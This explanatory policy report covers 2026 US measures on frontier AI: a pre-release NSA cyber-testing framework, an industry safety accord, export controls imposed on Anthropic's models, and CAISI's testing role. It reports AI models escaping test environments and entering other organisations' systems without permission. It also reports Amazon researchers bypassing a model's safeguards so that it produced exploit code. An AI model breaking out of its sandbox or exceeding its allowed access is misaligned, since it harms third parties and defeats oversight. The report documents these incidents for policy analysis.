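The order uses a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing models, to test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that reaches a threshold on it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon officials. The order does not separately name the official who decides whether a particular model has reached the threshold, but the NSA is the obvious candidate because it runs the test.

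There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Developers could train their models on published tasks, which would make the scores meaningless, and foreign governments could learn which attacks American officials fear most. The NSA also has the right expertise, because breaking into foreign networks is part of its job. But outside researchers cannot tell from secret tasks whether the threshold is sensible or whether the agency applies it equally to every company. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they decide how much a company learns about its own result.

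The order also would not cover a dangerous model that was mediocre at hacking, such as one that gave expert help with a biological weapon.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before the public release. For example, if a developer plans to release its model to a group of banks and software companies on October 1 and to the public in November, the government could start using it on September 1. The order sets no minimum period, so a developer could offer two days of access and still be within its terms.

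Access must come with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against leaks and theft by insiders. These protections matter because the files that make up a model are very valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. The order does not specify whether officials would receive those files or only connect to a copy on the developer's computers. Connecting to a copy would be much safer for the developer.

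The framework also does not say what should happen after the tests. It sets no pass mark and gives nobody the power to delay a release. If NSA staff found that a model could shut down a regional power grid, they could warn the grid's operators and try to persuade the developer to wait, but the government would need some other law to force a delay. The framework therefore gives officials time and information, which are much more useful when repairing software can reduce the danger than when the only remedy is to keep the model from the public.

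**Trusted partners.** Developers and officials are to choose together which organizations get early access to covered models. The stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. Many of these have small security teams and would struggle to get early access by themselves. But a security company that gets a new model a month before its competitors can also sell better products, and the order contains no criteria for choosing among companies.

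The Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, with the voluntary help of AI companies and infrastructure operators. Models like Mythos can find flaws faster than people can repair them. Several companies may also scan the same program and send its maker the same report, while nobody scans a more important one. The clearinghouse would divide up the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which repairs should come first, and help distribute the repairs.

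A central list of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. The NSA's involvement raises another difficulty, because the agency sometimes keeps flaws secret so that it can use them to spy on foreign governments. Since 2017 the White House has had a published process for deciding when agencies should disclose such flaws to the software's maker. Trump did not explain in the order how the clearinghouse fits with that process, and companies might share less if they suspected that the NSA could use their reports to spy.

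**Prosecution.** The instruction to the attorney general covers people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. It cites three criminal statutes, on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, and creates no new crime. The computer intrusion law mostly requires that someone act knowingly or intentionally, so it applies much more clearly to a hacker who directs an agent to attack a bank than to a developer whose agent breaks out of a test on its own.

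Trump ended the order's section on frontier models by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This rejects the FDA comparison. A developer may ignore the framework and release its model at any time, with no penalty under the order.

### Which deadlines officials met and who joined

Goryachev's *White House AI Safety Framework* reports that officials and companies completed the access framework by early August 2026, which would be on time or only slightly late. It lists Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants. The article is commentary on a personal website, so it is weak evidence for both claims. It also says testing takes place up to 30 days before public release, whereas the June order counts from the release to trusted partners. Either the companies negotiated a different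 starting point or Goryachev simplified.

xAI is missing from his list. That alone does not show that Musk's company refused, since it could have joined later or made its own arrangement. Smaller developers are missing too, and so are foreign ones, which an American framework would in any case struggle to reach.

The July 2 tasks are harder to judge. Trump asked the Pentagon and the Committee on National Security Systems only for "appropriate and expeditious action" on cyber defence, and almost any step would satisfy that. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether it was finished on time or how good it is. It is also unclear whether the clearinghouse was working by its deadline. This is unfortunate because the clearinghouse could reduce the harm from a model like Mythos more directly than any other part of the order.

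### The renaming order of September 29

Trump's next order on the subject, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", signed on September 29, 2026, concerns what the government calls AI and did not change any of this. Agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and they "will not acknowledge" the older terms where the rule applies, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), which quotes the order from the Federal Register.

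Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order defines SI as whatever federal law already defines as AI. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep their wording. Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations a week earlier because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

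The order's instruction to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, could have legal consequences. Trump gave him 60 days, until November 28, to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. Other laws borrow the statutory definition, so a substantive change could alter what they cover. The law firm Wiley noted this possibility in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*.

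Agencies have no deadline for switching from "AI" to "superintelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some were still writing "AI" in early December, although Trump had called people who do not use the new term "the enemy". Researchers and companies normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that would outperform the best human minds at almost everything. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned that people might not keep control of AI that improves itself without limits. In federal documents the word now also covers a program that sorts mail, which makes it harder for officials to write clearly about the danger Wang described.

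### What six companies promised the same day

Trump also hosted AI executives at the White House on September 29 and signed an accord with them, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Musk signed for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Amodei for Anthropic, chief executive Sundar Pichai for Google, and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Chief executive Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, whose main business is the chips that AI companies use. The meeting followed warnings from technology executives that the industry should slow down or risk losing control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes the accord at length.

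The companies did not promise to slow down. They promised what they called four layers of controls and audits:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that its models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
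3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and to update their standards as models improve.

The promise about hacking was a response to recent incidents. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Government access before release would not necessarily have prevented any of these incidents, because they occurred while developers were still testing the models. The accord therefore covers a danger that the June order leaves out.

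The second and fourth layers address another weakness, executives' ability to overrule their own safety staff. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the safety team would make such warnings harder to ignore. The size of this effect depends on whether the directors understand the technical reports and are willing to delay a profitable product.

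Much of this resembled the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023 from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and others, which included internal and external security testing before release. The board committee and the outside check on a company's controls go further. The outside check resembles the audits that Illinois will require by law. webindia123's detailed summary of the accord mentions no date by which the companies must hire an auditor, no standard for the auditor to apply, and no duty to publish the results.

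### What happens if a company breaks the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, so the direct consequence of a breach is embarrassment. The signatories said they would carry out the measures whether or not a law required them, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

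Some existing laws could still apply. The Federal Trade Commission treats it as deceptive when a company breaks a public promise that mattered to its customers, and it has brought many such cases over privacy. The accord's aim of giving customers confidence would help a case of this kind, but its vague terms would make a breach hard to prove. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. If a company copied the four layers into its framework and then ignored them, California could seek a penalty.

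The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and credited Trump's leadership. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and compared the accord to a constitution, although nobody can enforce the accord.

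### Can a developer refuse?

In its fact sheet on the June order, the White House contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's practice of working "hand-in-hand" with industry. The order's wording is consistent with this account, since it describes what developers "would be able to" do and contains no threats.

Commentators were more doubtful that participation was voluntary. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, from the German technology site heise, called developers "voluntold", meaning that someone else had volunteered them. TechTarget warned that businesses with federal contracts might be unofficially required to take part. Neither pointed to a threat in the text, so their argument depends on what officials can do outside it.

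The clause on licensing says only that the order's section on frontier models does not authorize a licence. Officials can still use their powers under other laws, which another clause expressly preserves. The licensing clause also does not rule out requirements that fall short of a licence. The government could, for example, make access a condition of a contract or, as Biden did, require reports under the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department gave developers an early example of these other powers when it sent Anthropic its export-control letter ten days after Trump signed the order.

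The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic is the best evidence that a company can suffer for refusing a government request. But that dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic had been willing to let the government work with Mythos. None of these accounts identifies a developer that suffered for refusing access before release. A company might reasonably fear the same treatment, but it would be inferring that from a different kind of refusal.

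The secret threshold puts pressure on developers even if no official threatens anyone. A company has to ask whether its model is covered, and asking tells the NSA that the model exists and roughly when it will be ready. The company will then find it awkward to decline the next step. A developer that never asks risks releasing a model that officials later say they should have seen first. Publishing even an approximate threshold would remove some of this pressure, but it would also reveal to foreign governments something about what the NSA can measure.

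Companies also have reasons other than fear to join. The NSA knows about attacks that a developer's own staff may never have seen, and its tests could reveal a serious problem before customers find it. If someone later misuses the model, the developer can say the government examined it. A company that wants to sell to the Pentagon benefits if the NSA already knows the product. OpenAI backed the order when the window was still 90 days, so its reported participation is poor evidence of coercion.

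Zuckerberg reportedly helped stop the order in May, but by August, if Goryachev is right, Meta had joined the framework. The shorter window may have met Zuckerberg's main objection, or Meta may not have wanted to be the only large developer outside a scheme that its competitors had joined. In the second case, Meta would have joined under a kind of pressure, but as much from the market as from the president.

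A court would ask the narrower question of whether a threat accompanied the request. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for the young, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. The Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that the distributors were free to ignore the notices, because people do not lightly disregard veiled threats from officials. The case concerned censorship, and a request to examine a model is not obviously the same thing. A developer would also need evidence of a threat connected to the request. The June order provides none, so the evidence would have to come from something like the emails and posts in Anthropic's lawsuit.

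The pressure was more visible on September 29. An executive who declined to sign the accord would have done so in front of their main competitors and the president, soon after three of the companies disclosed that their models had got out of control. But the accord commits companies to little beyond what a careful developer would want to do anyway, and it is vague enough that each company can decide how to comply.

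Companies may also find voluntary access harder to refuse once they are used to granting it. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for 30 days of government access, and said the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Once companies have built those 30 days into their plans, a law requiring them would change little, and companies would have fewer practical objections to raise in Congress.

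## The export-control letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours, and the public could not use the main one again until July 1.

### Licences, is-informed letters and deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls the export of "dual-use" items, civilian products and know-how that also have military uses. Its powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications too.

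An is-informed letter is a quicker and more private method. BIS tells one company in writing that a named item now needs a licence, even if no published rule covers it. In 2022 the bureau sent such letters to chip companies ahead of its October rule on exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). Such letters stop exporters from rushing goods out while officials are still writing the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the letters to chip companies usually concern particular foreign customers.

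Under the deemed-export rule, a company that gives a foreign national controlled technology or source code inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule exempts American citizens and green-card holders, but not people on work visas. For example, if a chip company needs a licence to send certain design files to India, it also needs one to show them to an Indian engineer working in California on a work visa.

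In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip controls in the Biden administration, said it generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of the rule's effect on American business. The letter to Anthropic contained no such exemption, even for the company's own staff.

### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and a small number of partners received Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. The government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand. A person close to Anthropic said officials had approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military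 intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House on Thursday. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met on Friday to discuss the matter. Officials then held three calls with Amodei, urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

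The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he had not provided specific details of the security concern.

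Americans lost access because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. An online service can block most users in a country by their internet addresses, but an address in Chicago does not show whether the user is an American or a visiting Canadian. Checking was harder for business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many companies build models into their own tools, so a foreign employee or contractor may use a model without logging in to it. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic could comply safely only by shutting everyone out.

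A licence requirement for users in a few named countries would have been much easier to apply and would have let most Americans keep access. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Lutnick's rule, by barring foreign staff from the model, might also have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix it.

### How much warning, and how serious a flaw

Administration officials describe the letter as a last resort. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that one official told Politico they had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them. Officials also said they could not reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for him around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes.

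In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix a problem. David Sacks said Amodei did refuse, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Both may describe the same conversation, since Amodei could have offered to fix the flaw but refused to withdraw the model.

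Even by the officials' account, they didn't try to reach Amodei until after Friday's White House meeting, so Anthropic had a few hours to respond to the Amazon finding. Anthropic may have known earlier that export controls were possible. The White House told Axios that it had threatened to impose them a couple of weeks before, after learning that a foreign organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). But that warning was about who could use Mythos and did not alert Anthropic to a problem with Fable 5's safeguards.

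This earlier dispute may help explain the letter. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said that suspicions about a China-linked group were part of the reason for the controls. Lutnick's stated legal ground, the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, fits that concern better than it fits Amazon's report. But most officials who spoke to the press emphasized the safeguards, and Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic had strengthened them. The claim about China also rests on one unnamed person and the White House's account.

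The two sides also disagree about how dangerous the flaw was. Sacks said it could turn Fable 5 into a working "cyber weapon". Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, Mythos. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

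More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter on June 14. Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told Sy and Hudgins in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that many specialists who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted.

On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about what Amazon found. It named the models it used for comparison, so others could check its claim, while the government has not published its evaluation. But the comparison does not rule out that the same bypass could have produced something worse. Officials had reason to worry about any gap in the safeguards of a model this good at hacking, and that was a good reason to demand an urgent repair. It is harder to see why the repair could not wait a few days, when weaker models on public sale could do what had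 alarmed officials.

Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth made that denial less convincing by celebrating the controls and saying they showed the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Two weeks later, however, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. So officials were worried about more than Anthropic's models, though OpenAI received a request before its model's general release, while Anthropic received a legal order three days after its own model's release.

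### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on June 26. He let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, which was reasonable because the government knew who would be using it.

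On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that he recorded in his letter. Anthropic would:

- look for security risks and address them without waiting for a complaint;
- work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future model releases;
- tell the government about malicious activity.

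Anthropic made more specific promises in its own announcement. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the models and their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them. It will quickly report significant safeguard bypasses and patterns of misuse, and join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up under the June order. It also promised to dedicate teams and computing power to joint research, and to help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

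Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model. But the classifier also stops more coding requests that are harmless. After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it had become more restrictive about coding and basic biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from a publisher whose founder sits on Amazon's board.

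Many of these promises extend work that Anthropic had already been doing with the government for almost two years, but Commerce can now enforce them. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane, which represented a customer suing the government over the June 12 letter, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing it back and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Early government access is voluntary under the June order, but Anthropic could now lose the right to offer its models if it stopped cooperating.

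### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first is 50 U.S.C. 4817, a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce control emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security, including through interim measures. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second is a BIS regulation that allows is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

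Section 4817 supports the government on one point, because it lists a notice to an individual exporter as an example of an interim control. But it also provides for an interagency process, with public notice and comment, to identify the technologies it covers. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process before acting and, if not, what allowed Commerce to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

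The military-intelligence regulation is an awkward basis for a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says there is no precedent for using it against every foreign person regardless of country. The paper accepts, though, that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence might use them. Officials could also argue that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agent can open an account from Canada. But that argument applies to almost any online service, and accepting it would make the regulation's list of countries largely meaningless.

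The more basic question is whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad uses its model. The weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, stay on computers Anthropic controls. A user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer. Under BIS regulations, a company "releases" technology when it reveals it to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access was not enough to count as a release.

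In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also taken the position that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked this power. The vote is useful but not conclusive evidence, since legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about existing law.

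Lawyers have suggested several ways to defend the letter:

- **The weights.** Rozenshtein considers them the clearest example of controlled technology. This argument could cover foreign employees who work directly with the weights, but not customers, who never receive them.
- **The answers.** The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a cyberattack tool might qualify. That would support blocking such instructions, but not stopping a Canadian from using Fable 5 to edit a contract. Lutnick also controlled the models themselves and did not identify any such item.
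- **Copying through use.** In distillation, a competitor collects a very large number of a model's answers and uses them to train its own. Commerce could argue that access therefore gives away part of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. People can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the deemed-export rule still does not cover the finished program.

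The essay also suggests that Anthropic might rely on an exemption for widely distributed software. That exemption seems unlikely to cover a model whose weights the company keeps to itself. But if selling access to Fable 5 does not count as distributing it, the government will also struggle to show that Anthropic released the technology. The government's theory is most plausible for the relatively few foreign employees who handle the weights, and much weaker for the customers, who were most of the people affected.

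No court ruled on the letter. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue, which HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) suggests may be faster and more effective. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes.

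Congress also made these letters harder to challenge in court by exempting decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A company therefore cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to have a letter set aside as arbitrary and capricious. It would have to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Whether remote access is an export is especially important for this reason, because a court might uphold even a badly reasoned letter if Commerce had the power to send it.

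### Kessler's testimony on interagency review

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on July 14 that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said BIS does not necessarily follow the same process for an is-informed letter as for a licence, so the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to sign off.

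Kessler's answer is reasonable for the military-intelligence regulation, which lets BIS notify an exporter directly. It does not answer the House members' question about Section 4817, which covers how the government identifies a technology. His answer also does not mean that Commerce acted alone. Bessent and Cairncross joined the calls with Amodei, and a White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings. But an informal consultation need not produce a written assessment that another department must approve, and a formal review before the letter went out might have exposed the problem of checking users' nationality.

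Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about Jassy's warning. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When she pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI might still have considered one gap serious in such a capable model, but nobody has published an assessment from before June 12 showing this.

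Kessler described the controls as a step toward objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). He also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. That remark is hard to reconcile with calling the path voluntary. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards, legal authority and appeal process for restricting models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

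Commerce could have used a more general method. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, BIS could publish a temporary classification for models with those features. Every developer would then be subject to the same threshold. Officials would still have to decide whether remote use counts as an export.

### The looser rules for AI chips

Commerce has been more willing to let China buy the chips used to train and run AI models. The main decisions since 2025 involve chips from Nvidia, the largest maker. The H20 is a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, the H200 is much more powerful, and Blackwell is the next generation.

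| Date | Decision | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Commerce restricts H20 sales to China | An is-informed letter requires Nvidia to obtain licences |
| August 2025 | The government allows H20 sales again | Nvidia agrees to give the government 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 8, 2025 | Trump announces that he will allow H200 sales to China | Approved customers only, with 25 percent going to the government |
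| January 13, 2026 | Commerce stops presuming that it will refuse licences for chips like the H200 | Case-by-case review, independent testing in the United States, and a cap of half the volume shipped to American customers |
| May 31, 2026 | Commerce issues guidance on Blackwell chips | Appears to let Chinese companies keep chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes |
| July 14, 2026 | Kessler confirms that H200 shipments have begun | Very few chips so far, although Commerce has approved licences worth about $10 billion |

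The last two entries come from Legis1 (2026), which reports that Republican Representative Bill Huizenga challenged Kessler over the May guidance. As of July, BIS had not added any company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies finding cited by S&P Global.

BIS has been stricter with companies that break the existing rules. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Lawmakers were more concerned about what the rules allow.

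The administration can defend treating the two technologies differently. A model that is very good at hacking can help an attacker the day he gets access, while a buyer of chips needs months and considerable expertise to build something comparable. Selling H200s also brings in revenue and may keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. Washington can keep the newest chips at home while selling older ones, though Anthropic could likewise have kept selling its older models in June.

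The reason Lutnick gave in his letter makes this defence less convincing. If the danger is that Chinese military intelligence will use advanced AI, chips matter too, because China can use them to train and run models without Anthropic's safeguards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026) says the Chinese military considers advanced American chips important to its modernization. McGuire pointed out that Canadians could not use Fable 5 in June while chips were still reaching China through loopholes.

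The letter also conflicted with the administration's plan to sell American AI abroad. A July 2025 order by Trump set up a programme to offer allies packages of American chips, models and software, with faster export licences for participating companies, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). An ally considering such a package now had to allow for Washington withdrawing the model overnight.

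Commerce's decisions on chips and models are more alike in method than in aim. It imposed licence requirements on Nvidia and Anthropic by private letter, then relaxed them after negotiations in which Nvidia agreed to share revenue and Anthropic agreed to security commitments. This approach lets officials respond quickly to new facts, but it makes the outcome depend on what each company can offer. The shared method does not explain why a Chinese company may buy an H200 chip when a Canadian could not use Fable 5.

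Some members of Congress want firmer limits on chips. On January 21, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write the existing restrictions on the most advanced chips into law. In April the committee approved more export-control bills aimed at China, while the administration held back on significant new restrictions (Bloomberg Law, *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House*, 2026).

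## Appointments and departures in federal AI offices

Kessler attributed the evaluation of Fable 5 to CAISI. The office leads the government's unclassified testing of frontier models, so decisions about Anthropic and other developers can depend on how well it works. It is small and has no statute of its own. Six days after Kessler's testimony in July 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that CAISI's director was leaving after three months in the job.

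### What CAISI does and what it cannot do

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors in foreign models and opposes foreign rules it considers burdensome to American companies.

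None of this gives CAISI the power to demand a model from a developer, delay a release, order a repair or impose a fine. It can only report what it finds to officials who have such powers, as the Commerce Department's export-control bureau did in June.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) is a good example of the work. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious result, whereas the strongest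 models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

The simulated network had no defenders, so the first test is a better guide to what the model could do to a small, badly protected business than to a bank. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Outsiders normally need the developer's help to do that, which is one reason CAISI needs good relations with the companies.

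CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the new agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research, and that CAISI renegotiated the earlier ones to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration to evaluate models that agencies may buy.

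Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. That is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* on ABC News. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

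On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

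### What changed with the name

The Biden administration created the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. When Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer face such limits. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the office kept testing models, though people had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI.

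NIST (2026) set out the new priorities in a March 2026 presentation that listed five focus areas for CAISI. Three were about spreading American AI at home and abroad or tracking competition with China. The other two were the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries. This is a narrower idea of safety than the one in Biden's order, which also covered civil rights. But testing for the frontier-model dangers that most worry officials changed less than Lutnick's language suggested.

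After Trump's order of September 29, 2026, the office changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### The directors since February 2025

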